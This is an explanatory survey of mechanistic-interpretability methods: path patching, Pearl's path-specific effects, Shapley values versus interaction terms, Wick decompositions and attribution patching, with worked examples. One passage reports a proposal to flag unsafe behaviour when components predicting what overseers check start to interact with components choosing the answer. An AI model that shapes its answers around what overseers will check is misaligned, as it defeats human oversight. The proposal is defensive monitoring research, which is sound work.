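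The researchers then forced three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours in each prompt. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, but this is less impressive than it looks because they used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. Better evidence comes from further along the route, where the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the IOI map.

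### A general form for any set of routes

The IOI procedure tests one connection at a time. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) generalised it to test whether, across a whole network, only a certain set of routes from input to output is important.

Routes overlap, which makes them hard to alter separately. If two later components use the output of the same earlier one, changing that output affects both. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues solve this by giving each later component its own copy of the earlier one and of everything that feeds into it. Once this has been done throughout the network, each route starts from its own copy of the input. The researcher gives the clean input to the routes claimed to be important and the corrupted input to all the others. If the claim is right, the output should barely change.

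A small network with two layers and residual connections shows how this works. The first layer computes f0(x) = 2x and adds its input back, giving A = f0(x) + x. The second layer computes f1(z) = z² and also adds its input back, so the output is f1(A) + A. There are four routes, because the input can pass through f0 or skip it, and then pass through f1 or skip it. Giving each route its own copy of the input turns the output into

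(2x₃ + x₂)² + 2x₁ + x₀.

x₃ feeds the route through f0 and then f1, x₂ feeds the route that skips f0 and goes through f1, x₁ feeds the route that goes through f0 and skips f1, and x₀ feeds the route that skips both layers. The clean input is 1 and the corrupted input is 0.

| Routes given the corrupted input | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| none | 12 | 0 |
| input, f0, f1 | 4 | 8 |
| input, skip, f1 | 7 | 5 |
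| both routes into f1 | 3 | 9 |
| input, f0, output | 10 | 2 |
| input, skip, output | 11 | 1 |
| all four | 0 | 12 |

Activation patching on f0 changes x₃ and x₁ together and lowers the output by 10. Path patching shows that 8 of that drop passes through f1 and 2 reaches the output directly.

The effects of the two routes into f1 do not add up, however. Patching them separately lowers the output by 8 and 5, a total of 13, but patching both lowers it by only 9. This is because f1 squares the sum of its inputs. With both routes clean, it gives (2 + 1)², of which 4 comes from the first route, 1 from the second and 4 from the cross term, 2 × 2 × 1. The cross term disappears if either route is corrupted, so the separate experiments count it twice. The routes therefore have an interaction of +4, in the same sense as components do. Path patching gives a finer description than component scores do,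 but it still leaves open how to divide a joint effect.

The general form can also isolate a route that the four-pass procedure cannot. In the three-head example, suppose P suppresses B and B comes later in the network. Patching the connection from F to P with the four passes changes P's output in the final run. Because B is not held fixed, it becomes active and restores the answer, so the connection seems to have no effect. With separate copies, a researcher can corrupt only the route from F through P to the output. The copy of P that feeds B stays clean, so B stays suppressed and the logit difference falls by 4.

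When a hypothesis rules out several routes, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give them all the same corrupted input. Suppose that three components compute the same function and a later component averages their outputs. A shared corrupted input gives an average that the network could produce normally, whereas three different inputs give a mixture of their values, which may make later components behave unusually.

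Using the same input also allows opposing routes to cancel. If one route carries x and another carries roughly −x, corrupting either alone changes the output, but corrupting both leaves it almost unchanged. A hypothesis can then correctly leave out the pair, even though each route matters by itself.

### Average unexplained effect and proportion explained

To score a hypothesis, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare the output of the patched network with that of the original. The average unexplained effect (AUE) is the average difference between the two over many pairs of clean and corrupted inputs:

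AUE = average of δ(original output, patched output),

where δ is a measure of how far apart two outputs are, such as the absolute difference between two numbers. A perfect hypothesis has an AUE of zero. The average total effect (ATE) is the same quantity when every route gets the corrupted input. Dividing one by the other gives a percentage:

proportion explained = (1 − AUE/ATE) × 100%.

In the two-layer example with its single pair of inputs, the ATE is 12. To test the hypothesis that only the two routes into f1 are important, we corrupt the other two. This has an effect of 3, so the hypothesis explains 75% of the ATE. Corrupting the routes into f1 instead has an effect of 9, so the opposite hypothesis, that only the routes around f1 are important, explains 25%. The percentage explained can fall below zero if the patched output is further from the original than a fully corrupted one.

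The AUE takes the size of the error on each input before averaging, so an output that is too high on one prompt and too low on another counts as two errors. Wang and colleagues instead compared averages and found that their circuit's logit difference was within 13% of the full model's, but errors in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that cancellation is sometimes useful. In prompts about which of two animals is bigger, the model's general tendency to predict common words affects the answer. Adding matching prompts about which is smaller makes this tendency cancel on average, leaving the routes that deal with size.

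A low AUE shows only that the chosen routes are sufficient on the tested inputs; the network may also use other routes.

### Pearl's path-specific effects

The idea of an effect along a chosen route comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), first presented in 2001, starts from the usual way of measuring a direct effect, which is to change the cause while holding everything between it and the outcome fixed. Indirect effects cannot be measured this way, because the direct link has no variable to hold fixed.

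Pearl's solution was to deactivate links instead of fixing variables. Suppose X affects Z, Z affects W and W affects the outcome Y, but X also affects W directly and Z also affects Y directly. To measure only the effect that travels from X through Z and W to Y, Pearl gives W the new value of Z but the old value of X, and gives Y the new value of W but the old value of Z. Z then has two values, a new one for W and an old one for Y. The copies in path patching likewise let one component have two values.

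Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that their method computes a path-specific effect exactly. In Pearl's terms, the clean input is the old value, the corrupted input is the new value, and the routes claimed to be unimportant are the selected paths. The ATE used in the proportion explained also comes from Pearl. The IOI procedure fits the same definition if the sender's output is the cause and the selected paths run from the sender to the receiver without passing through another head, then continue to the logits.

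Path-specific effects are much easier to measure in networks than in people. To find the direct effect of a drug, a doctor would need to know how each patient would behave with and without treatment, but can usually observe only one. Pearl showed that some path-specific effects cannot be calculated from data even in simple causal models with no hidden common causes. With a network, a researcher can run both inputs, save all the activations and combine them in any way.

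Pearl also explains why effects along different routes need not add up. In linear models, the direct and indirect effects sum to the total. In nonlinear models, the total equals one effect minus the other, with the other measured for the reverse change. In the two-layer network, for example, corrupting both routes into f1 lowers the output by 9. This equals the drop of 8 from corrupting only the route through f0, plus the gain of 1 from restoring only the skip route after both are corrupted.

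In another of Pearl's examples, a patient takes aspirin only if treated, and the treatment works only with aspirin. The treatment has no direct effect if the doctor withholds aspirin, as in the untreated case, but has one if the doctor gives aspirin whether or not the patient is treated. Path patching is limited in a similar way because it measures a route's effect while holding the other routes at their clean values, so a route that shows no effect could still matter when the other routes take different values.

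### Testing the standard account of induction heads

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to check a well-known explanation of how induction heads continue repeated text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 assigns a high probability to "athan" as the next token, because "athan" followed "N" before. In the standard account, which Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2021, two heads produce this prediction together. A previous-token head marks "athan" as the token that came after "N". When "N" appears again, an induction head in a later layer attends to the marked token and copies it.

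The test used a model with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP layers, trained on web pages from the OpenWebText dataset. Head 0.0 attended mainly to the previous token, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 behaved like induction heads. The researchers took the first 300 tokens of 100,000 held-out examples and measured the model's loss on each token, which is low when the model gives the actual next token a high probability. They first tested the hypothesis that no route through the two induction heads matters. Corrupting all those routes changed the loss by an average of 0.702 per token, which they defined as 0% explained.

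| Hypothesis | What it added | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | The standard account | 28.2% |
| Positional | Copies of the current token made by first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Long | Matches of up to three tokens | 55.2% |
| Final | Copying of earlier words regardless of context | 73.5% |

The initial hypothesis was that the induction heads' values and queries depend only on the token at the relevant position, and their keys only on the previous-token head. Tested separately, the three parts of this hypothesis explained 64.1%, 48.7% and about 53%. Together they explained only 28.2%, so the standard account missed most of what these heads do on ordinary text.

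The researchers based their first refinement on attention patterns, which showed that several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position and so write a transformed copy of the current token into the residual stream. Including routes through these heads raised the proportion explained to 86.2% for values and 72.6% for queries. The induction heads evidently used the transformed copies as well as the original token.

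The keys barely improved, reaching 55.8%, which suggested that the induction heads were also using tokens further back. Some first-layer heads, particularly head 0.6, attend to several recent tokens. The second refinement allowed the model to match a sequence of up to three tokens instead of one. A longer match is better evidence that the text is repeating, but the change explained only another 6.6 percentage points.

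For the third refinement, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared the patched and original models' losses on individual tokens. In one news article, "Newport Folk" appeared first and "Newport Jazz" later. The original model predicted "Folk" again. The patched model, which was less capable of induction, did better on "Jazz" but worse on words such as "Newport" that had already appeared. The researchers proposed that head 1.5 also has a simpler behavior, which they called parroting, in which it raises the score of words that have appeared before, regardless of what came just before them.

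They checked this by scoring two groups of tokens separately. The reported errors imply that the long hypothesis explained about 76% of the effect on tokens where induction is useful, but only 46% on uncommon words that repeat. Adding the routes needed for parroting brought the share explained overall to 73.5%.

A larger set of routes will usually explain more, so the rising percentages are weak evidence by themselves. The study is informative because some additions helped far more than others, and the parroting idea fitted the difference between the two groups of tokens. More than a quarter of the effect remained unexplained, even though the model was far simpler than GPT-2.

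Narrow behaviours are easier to localise. In a second study, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prompted GPT-2 small with text of the form "The organization estimates that 42-", using numbers from 0 to 100. Keeping only the routes through two of the 144 heads and the routes that pass through no head explained 72.8% of the effect. With eight heads instead of two, the figure was 98.0%. These results probably differ from those of the induction study largely because the prompts were identical except for one number.

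### Later uses

Once researchers know a route, they can study what passes along it. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) used path patching on GPT-Neo-1.3B to find routes that affect whether the model predicts "she" or "he" after a name, including one through heads 6.6, 9.1 and 13.11. They multiplied the weight matrices along this route to calculate which direction in the residual stream it responds to. Routes that affect whether the model predicts "nurse" or "programmer" after a name also began with heads 6.6 and 9.1, and responded to almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.966 (1 means identical). The model therefore seems to use the same information about gender for pronouns and for occupations, which a list of important heads would not have shown.

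By 2026, path patching was an established tool. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes it as a way to measure the effect of a single edge and as the basic step in one method of automated circuit search. Most recent studies still follow Wang and colleagues in starting at the output and tracing the behaviour backwards.

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied path patching to CodeLlama-13B, a model trained on program code. Their prompts describe the contents of several boxes, add an instruction such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and ask what a box contains. They identified four successive groups of heads. The early heads connect objects to boxes, and the late heads raise the score of the right object. They traced one circuit for objects in the original description and another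 for objects added later. The two circuits shared a fair number of heads in the late groups but few in the early groups.

When Tang and colleagues patched each group of heads from one circuit into the other, the earliest group was the most interchangeable, even though the two circuits had few heads in common there. Different heads were doing a similar job, although the previous result alone would suggest that the model connects new objects to boxes in a different way. Knowing which components lie on a route is therefore not enough to tell whether two mechanisms are the same.

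In *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) combined path patching with activation patching to study how models choose between "them" and a singular pronoun. After "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", "them" is natural. The corrupted prompt replaces "sister" with "bike", which makes "them" unnatural. Dang and colleagues found three groups of heads: one links mentions of the same person, another identifies the people who form a plural, and the third chooses the pronoun.

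Some methods called path patching do not isolate a route. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, mapped connections between heads while models such as Llama-3.1-8B worked through logic problems step by step. Their procedure corrupts the sender in a clean run, records the receiver's output, and puts that output into a second clean run. As the paper describes it, the heads between the sender and the receiver can change their outputs in the first run. A high score therefore shows that the sender influences the receiver, possibly through other heads, so an arrow in this map is weaker evidence of a specific route than an arrow in the IOI circuit.

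Other researchers have used path patching to help design models and to study networks that don't process language. *HydraHead* (2026), which proposes combining different kinds of attention within a model, uses it to learn how heads contribute to one another. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. Ablation had identified six important heads but could not show which carried useful information independently. Path patching measured a direct effect of +4.25 for one head in the first layer and +0.71 for one in the last layer. The other four had negative effects, between −1.13 and −2.95.

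Those four heads need not be harmful in the intact network. According to the paper, their clean outputs make sense only alongside the signal from the first head, so transplanting one of them alone creates an inconsistent state that lowers performance. In IOI, by contrast, the negative name movers do write in the opposite direction to the names they attend to. A negative effect along a route can have either cause, and Wang and colleagues could tell which only by examining what the heads wrote.

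## The case for measuring interactions instead of dividing them

Some researchers object to dividing a joint effect among components at all. In the three-head example, the feeder head F and the primary head P together produce a logit difference of 4, and neither produces anything alone. On this view, the effect should be attributed to the pair. Giving half to each head adds a fairness rule to an already complete measurement and discards information researchers may need, such as which heads are safe to remove together.

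*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues) compares two models with three inputs, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃. If all three inputs are 1 and their averages are 0, both models output 3 and every input has a Shapley value of 1. But in the second model, a small increase in x₂ raises the output twice as much as the same increase in x₁. The Shapley values don't show this because x₂ and x₃ each receive half of the 2 that they produce jointly. *Shapley Sets* (2023) uses the second model to argue for assigning the 2 to x₂ and x₃ as a group.

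Dividing an interaction between inputs can also make an important input look irrelevant. Kumar and colleagues imagine an admissions model that computes g + d − 2gd, where g (the applicant's gender) and d (the department) are each 1 or −1. The model admits anyone who scores above 0. An applicant with g = 1 and d = 1 scores 0, so the model rejects her. Each input contributes 1 on its own, and their interaction contributes −2. Splitting the −2 equally gives both inputs a Shapley value of 0, although changing the gender alone would raise the score to 2 and lead the model to admit the applicant.

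### A term for every set of components

The alternative is to write the value function as a sum of terms, with one term m(T) for each set of components T:

v(S) = sum over all T inside S of m(T).

The terms come from the measured values by alternately adding and subtracting:

m(S) = sum over all T inside S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T).

Mathematicians call this the Möbius transform, and game theorists call m(S) the Harsanyi dividend. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) credits John Harsanyi with proving in 1963 that the terms add up to the total. Each term is v(S) minus the terms of every smaller set inside S. For a pair, it is the interaction I(A, B) measured with all other components ablated. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) proves that no other choice of terms reproduces v for every coalition.

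In the three-head example, no head produces anything alone and neither do P and B together, so those terms are zero. The others are

- m(F, P) = 4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 4
- m(F, B) = 4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 4
- m(F, P, B) = 4 − 4 − 4 − 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 − 0 = −4.

These are the same three parts that the Shapley axioms divided equally earlier, giving 8/3 to F and 2/3 each to P and B. In general, a component's Shapley value is the sum of its equal shares in all the terms that include it:

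φ(i) = sum over all S containing i of m(S)/|S|.

*InstaSHAP* (2025) traces this formula to Shapley's 1953 paper, and *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) gives a proof.

The Shapley values don't determine the individual and interaction terms, because three heads have seven such terms apart from the baseline but only three Shapley values. Three heads that independently add 8/3, 2/3 and 2/3 to the logit difference have the same Shapley values as F, P and B. Ablating the last two would lower the logit difference by 4/3 in that network, but ablating P and B lowers it by 4 in the example.

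Kumar and colleagues would keep the Shapley value but report a second quantity, the Shapley residual, to warn of interactions. A component's residual is zero if it adds the same amount to every coalition, and the residual's size measures the departure from that case. In the model x₁ + 2x₂x₃, the residual is zero for x₁ but not for x₂ or x₃. It is also zero for x₂ and x₃ treated as a unit, which shows that these two inputs interact only with each other.

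### Wick products and cumulants

In a coalition, each component is either intact or ablated. *Generalized Wick Decompositions* (MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, 2023) gives a related decomposition for functions of variables that can take any value. Its method ablates a variable by resampling it, which means replacing it with its value from a randomly chosen example.

The worked example is f(x, y) = xy. Suppose x averages 1 and y averages 2 over the reference examples, the two vary independently, and the input to explain has x = 3 and y = 5. The output, 15, then has four parts.

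| Part | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Average output | E[XY] | 2 |
| x with an average y | (x − E[X]) × E[Y] | 4 |
| y with an average x | E[X] × (y − E[Y]) | 3 |
| x and y together | (x − E[X])(y − E[Y]) − Cov(X, Y) | 6 |

Resampling x alone lowers the average output by 10, which is the joint 6 plus the 4 that x contributes with an average y. Resampling y alone lowers it by 9, which is the same 6 plus 3. Both single ablations remove the joint 6, so their drops add up to 19, but resampling both variables together lowers the output by only 13.

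The joint part is called the Wick product. Its formula subtracts the covariance of x and y, which is zero here because they are independent. If large values of x usually came with large values of y, the average output would already include some of that association, so the formula would subtract it. The Wick product therefore measures how much x and y reinforce each other on this input beyond what is normal in the data.

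Nothing in the argument requires f to be a product. For any function of two variables, the generalised Wick product is

f(x, y) − E[f(x, Y)] − E[f(X, y)] + 2E[f with X and Y drawn separately] − E[f with X and Y drawn together].

If X and Y are independent, the last two averages are equal, and the expression becomes the pairwise interaction I(x, y) with resampling as the ablation.

The Wick product describes one input, and its average over the reference examples is always zero. To measure an interaction across a whole dataset, MacLeod and colleagues use a generalised cumulant. For two variables x and y, it is the average output when both come from the same example minus the average when they come from different examples. If f is the product of x and y, this is the ordinary covariance. With three variables, there are five terms, one for each way of dividing the variables into groups whose values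 come from the same example. Two independent variables always give zero, even if the network multiplies them together on every input, so a zero does not rule out an interaction.

The decomposition also applies to routes, because path patching gives each route its own copy of the input, and these copies can serve as the variables. In the earlier two-layer network, with the corrupted input as the only reference example, the Wick product of the two routes into f1 is 4. This is the cross term that the separate patching experiments counted twice.

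In a post introducing the method, MacLeod and colleagues propose using interactions to detect unsafe behaviour. Developers could record a model's attributions on closely supervised data and compare them with its attributions on new data. A somewhat higher score for a familiar component may mean little, but a new interaction would be a qualitative change. For example, components that predict what overseers will check might begin to work with components that choose the answer. They do not test this idea in the post.

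### Indices that stop at pairs

A researcher can measure interactions without listing every term by stopping at a chosen set size. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020) do this in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, which scores every set of up to k components. The score of a set with fewer than k components is its Möbius term. To score a set of exactly k, one restores the components in a random order, measures the set's interaction given the components restored before its first member, and averages over orders. The scores for sets of k also include all interactions among more than k components, so the scores of all sets still sum to the full effect. With k = 1, the index is the Shapley value.

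With k = 2, each of the three pairs gets a third of the −4 shared by F, P and B. The older Shapley interaction index uses different weights and does not preserve the total.

| Method | F and P | F and B | P and B | Total of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius terms | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4, including −4 for the triple |
| Shapley-Taylor, k = 2 | 8/3 | 8/3 | −4/3 | 4 |
| Shapley interaction index | 2 | 2 | −2 | 6, including the Shapley values |

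Both indices give P and B a negative score, which correctly suggests that they are substitutes. But the score is an average, so it doesn't show that their interaction is −4 when F is intact and 0 when F is ablated.

Aghilar and colleagues argue that no single signed score per pair can represent such cases. In their XOR of three inputs, all of the effect comes from the triple, but the Shapley interaction index still gives each pair 1/4 or −1/4. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair zero if k is at least 3, because the triple then has its own score. With k = 2, the formula of Dhamdhere and colleagues also spreads the effect over the pairs.

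Aghilar and colleagues instead report two numbers for each pair, the strongest positive interaction and the strongest negative one across all settings of the other components. For P and B these are 0 and −4, and for F and P they are 4 and 0, so the two relationships stay separate. However, each number comes from a single extreme coalition. It does not show how common that coalition is, and measurement noise will tend to exaggerate the number.

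Pair scores have already proved informative about inputs. *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) measured interactions between words in GPT-2 and BERT by ablating two tokens separately and together. In BERT, tokens within an idiom such as "break a leg" interacted more than other pairs the same distance apart. GPT-2 showed this pattern mainly when the tokens were further apart and further from the predicted word. In a speech model, neighbouring slices of sound interacted more at the boundary between a vowel and a consonant than between two consonants. Phonetics would predict this, because nearby consonants shape the sound of a vowel. The paper measured only the size of each interaction, so its scores don't show whether two parts depend on each other or substitute for each other.

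### Interactions inside activation patching

Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue for measuring interactions among network components instead of dividing them. They show that standard activation patching already includes an interaction in each component's score, whether or not the researcher wants to measure one.

The argument compares four results: the clean run, the corrupted run, the clean run after noising the component and the corrupted run after denoising it. The paper defines three quantities:

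- The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the drop in the result caused by noising.
- The pure indirect effect (PIE) is the gain caused by denoising.
- The interaction (INT) is clean − noised − denoised + corrupted.

Therefore, NIE = PIE + INT. INT has the same formula as I(A, B), with the component as A and everything that bypasses it as B. The names vary between authors, and Pearl used "natural indirect effect" for what this paper calls the pure effect.

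The residual stream always provides a bypass around a component. Replacing the component's output leaves the rest of the stream at that point unchanged, including the outputs of earlier layers and of other heads in the same layer. Later layers then transform the replaced output and the rest of the stream together.

The earlier two-layer network gives a numerical example of the decomposition. The component f0 outputs 2 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and the skip connection around it carries 1 and 0 respectively. The rest of the network computes z² + z, where z is the sum of the two.

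| Output of f0 | Skip connection | Network output |
|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | 12 |
| corrupted | clean | 2 |
| clean | corrupted | 6 |
| corrupted | corrupted | 0 |

Noising f0 lowers the output by 10, and denoising it raises the output by 6. The interaction is the difference, 4. The skip connection contributes 2 on its own, so the total is 6 + 2 + 4 = 12.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also prove how large the interaction can be. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B the change in the bypass, and Ψ the function that turns the residual stream into the final result. If Ψ is smooth, then

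INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where H̄ is the average matrix of second derivatives of Ψ over the parallelogram whose corners are the four runs. The size of INT is therefore at most the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the greatest curvature of Ψ in that region. In the two-layer network, the changes are 2 and 1 and the second derivative of z² + z is 2, which gives 2 × 1 × 2 = 4.

The bound predicts that interactions will be small when the clean and corrupted prompts are similar. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested this by ranking all of a model's heads by NIE and by PIE, then calculating the rank correlation between the two lists.

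| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, with the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, with unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, with unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the subject-verb task, the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. In Greater-Than, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The two IOI results for GPT-2 small are the best test of the prediction, because they differ only in their corrupted prompts.

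A correlation over all heads can exaggerate the practical problem, since most heads matter little and their order may be close to arbitrary, but important heads also change rank between PIE and NIE. Name mover 9.9 has a PIE of 2.575 and an interaction of −2.281, so its NIE is 0.294 and it falls from first to twelfth. Induction head 5.5 has a PIE of 0.020 and an interaction of 1.062, which raises it from nineteenth to second. Its signal about the repeated name has almost no effect when the rest of the model is processing a prompt with unrelated names.

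### Several components at once

Patching several components adds interactions among them. Let Y(C) be the result after noising every component in C. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

Y(none) − Y(C) = sum of the NIEs in C + sum of xINT(T) over every set T of two or more components in C,

where xINT(T) is the part of the damage from noising T that its smaller subsets do not explain. Each NIE can in turn be split into a PIE and an INT. This is a Möbius decomposition of the damage, starting from the intact network and removing components. The decomposition of v above starts from the fully ablated network and restores them. For F, P and B, the two give different terms.

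| Set | Term when restoring heads | Term when ablating heads |
|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 4 |
| P | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| F and P | 4 | 0 |
| F and B | 4 | 0 |
| P and B | 0 | 4 |
| F, P and B | −4 | −4 |
| Total | 4 | 4 |

This weakens the claim that a joint effect simply belongs to a set. The effect belongs to F with P and to F with B when heads are restored, but to F alone and to P with B when they are ablated. Both descriptions are correct, and a researcher has to choose a starting point before reporting either. The Shapley values do not depend on this choice, since dividing each term equally among its heads gives 8/3 for F and 2/3 each for P and B in either column. A supporter of Shapley values could fairly count this as an advantage of the method.

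Treating whole groups of heads as components explains why ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small harms performance on the IOI task less than ablating only the 26 circuit heads. Ablating the circuit heads alone has an effect of 4.75, and ablating the other heads alone has an effect of 1.44. These add up to 6.19, and an interaction term of −2.52 brings the total down to the measured 3.68, allowing for rounding. The result held for 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so it does not come from a few unusual prompts.

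With the two groups as players, the outside heads' Shapley value would be about 0.18, the average of their contributions with the circuit intact (1.44) and with it ablated (−1.08). That value would wrongly suggest that these heads hardly matter.

### Whether so many terms can explain anything

One objection to measuring interactions is that the number of terms doubles with each added component. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have more than 67 million terms, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³. A complete list would contain the same information as the table of coalition values it came from, so it would be no easier to understand.

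One reply is that most terms may be close to zero. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) reports that when every term was computed for sets of input variables in trained networks, only a few were large. ProxySPEX, an algorithm that learns large interactions from a sample of coalitions, relies on this kind of sparsity. But the evidence in *HarsanyiNet* concerns inputs, and components that substitute for one another are a difficult case. If the three name movers and eight backups were perfect substitutes, restoring them would give 2,047 equally large terms with alternating signs. Ablating them would give only one nonzero term, because the output would disappear only after all eleven were gone. For eleven heads that all need one another, restoring would give the single term and ablating would give the 2,047. The number of large interactions can therefore depend on whether the analysis starts from the ablated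 or the intact network, and a network that contains both patterns may have many from either starting point.

Another reply is to measure sums of interactions. Gong and colleagues ablate a chosen set of heads and measure how much this changes the effect of ablating another candidate head. They prove that the change equals the sum of all the interactions between the candidate and the chosen set. With three heads in the set, one comparison per candidate covers seven interactions, and the number of runs grows only linearly with the number of candidates.

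However, interactions of opposite sign can cancel in the sum. In the three-head example, ablating P raises the effect of ablating B from 0 to 4, which reveals the backup. Ablating both F and P leaves the effect of ablating B at 0, because the interaction of 4 between P and B cancels the interaction of −4 among all three heads. The method therefore works only if the researcher removes the right set.

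Vaidvanathan and colleagues use interactions as a diagnostic, as epidemiologists do, and do not propose listing every one. In a study of stomach infections that they cite, drinking alcohol made infection more likely in younger people and less likely in older ones, so the useful finding was that the effect depended on age. In a network, computing each head's INT takes only two runs, plus the clean and corrupted runs that all heads share. A large value is a sign that the head's score depends on the state of the rest of the model, and a value near zero suggests that its NIE and PIE can be used interchangeably on those prompts.

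In the IOI circuit, the values also reflect what the heads do. The name movers and most of their backups have negative interactions with the rest of the model. The heads that detect the repeated name have positive interactions and almost no pure effect. The negative name movers have a negative pure effect and a positive interaction.

The sign of I(A, B) is not enough to identify a mechanism. The S-inhibition heads and the earlier heads that supply them depend on each other, and I(A, B) is positive for all 36 pairs, as expected. Ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 halves the harm done by head 10.7, a negative name mover, so 10.7 also depends on 8.6. But I(A, B) is negative for this pair and for the other seven pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover. A negative value normally indicates substitutes, but here it arises because the effect that depends on the S-inhibition head is harmful.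 Vaidvanathan and colleagues could interpret these numbers because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what each head does.

They also tried the diagnostic on a circuit that nobody had studied by ablating components in combination. Earlier work on Greater-Than described GPT-2 small's first few MLP layers mostly as a chain, in which later layers use the output of earlier ones. With layers numbered from 0, ablating MLP 1 lowered the model's score by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, 0.216 more than the sum, so MLP 2 partly compensates for the loss of MLP 1. It also partly compensates for the loss of MLP 3. A different form of ablation gave the same pattern. Four measurements per pair revealed an overlap that the chain description had missed, but they do not show what the overlapping layers compute.

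## The case for additive estimates and learned selections

A researcher who wants to switch off a capability, shrink a model or choose a few heads to study by hand needs to know which components matter most, or which small set is enough. A good ranking provides this without a list of interactions. A score can be wrong by a third and still put the right head first, and a few extra ablations will show whether any head does not belong at the top. Researchers who take this view use either additive estimates, which treat the effect of ablating several components as the sum of their scores, or learned selections, which come from training a mask over the components so that the network keeps its behaviour with most of them ablated.

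### Attribution patching

Activation patching requires a separate run of the model for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) give the example in *AtP* of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model with 2.7 billion neuron outputs to patch on a 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching, which they credit to Neel Nanda, replaces these runs with a first-order estimate.

Let a be a component's output and L(a) the result when the rest of the clean run responds to it. Close to the clean value, L is roughly a straight line, so

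L(a corrupted) − L(a clean) ≈ (a corrupted − a clean) × (gradient of L at a clean).

If a is a vector, the estimate is the sum of the products for its entries. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every component, so two forward passes and one backward pass produce estimates for all the components on a pair of prompts.

In the earlier two-layer network, the output is z² + z and z is 3 on the clean input, so the gradient is 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. Corrupting f0 lowers z by 2, so the estimated drop is 7 × 2 = 14, while the real drop is 10. The estimate is too large because the curve gets flatter as z falls.

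A refinement called integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. Here the gradient rises steadily from 1 to 7, with an average of 4, so f0 scores 4 × 2 = 8 and the skip connection scores 4 × 1 = 4. These scores add up to the total effect of 12 and equal the Shapley values of the two parts. The match depends on the form of the interaction. If the joint term were a²s instead of 2as, integrated gradients would assign two thirds of it to a, while the Shapley value would still assign half.

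### Saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues identified two situations in which attribution patching misses important components. One is saturation. When only one key changes, its attention weight is an S-shaped (sigmoid) function of its match score with the query. If that score falls from 8 to −4, the weight drops from 0.9997 to 0.018, but attribution patching estimates a drop of only 0.004 because the curve is almost flat at 8.

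AtP\*, an improved version of attribution patching, recalculates the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the steps that follow. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less computation than two forward passes.

The other failure is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a real effect of 0.1. If the indirect reduction is estimated as 1.0 instead of 0.9, the two effects cancel and the component appears to do nothing. AtP\* therefore repeats the estimate once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and averages the absolute values of the results. This helps because effects that cancel in the full network usually stop cancelling when the gradient through one of the layers involved is removed.

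Setting a layer's gradient to zero is equivalent to holding its output at the clean value, as path patching does with the heads it freezes. In the three-head example, suppose P suppresses B, and B's response cancels P's direct effect of 4. The estimate that omits B's layer shows P's direct effect, so the average over layers is no longer zero. AtP\* can therefore flag some components that single ablation misses, although it is designed to approximate single patches.

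Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted the forward passes needed to compute the estimates and then to patch components in order of estimated importance until they found the truly important ones. Attribution patching needed far fewer passes than patching components in random order or in groups. It did only somewhat worse when the two prompts were unrelated text, so its success does not depend on carefully matched prompts.

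On single prompt pairs, AtP\* also found a small minority of important components that plain AtP had ranked very low. Across many prompts, its correction for cancellation helped less, because effects that cancel on one prompt often do not cancel on another.

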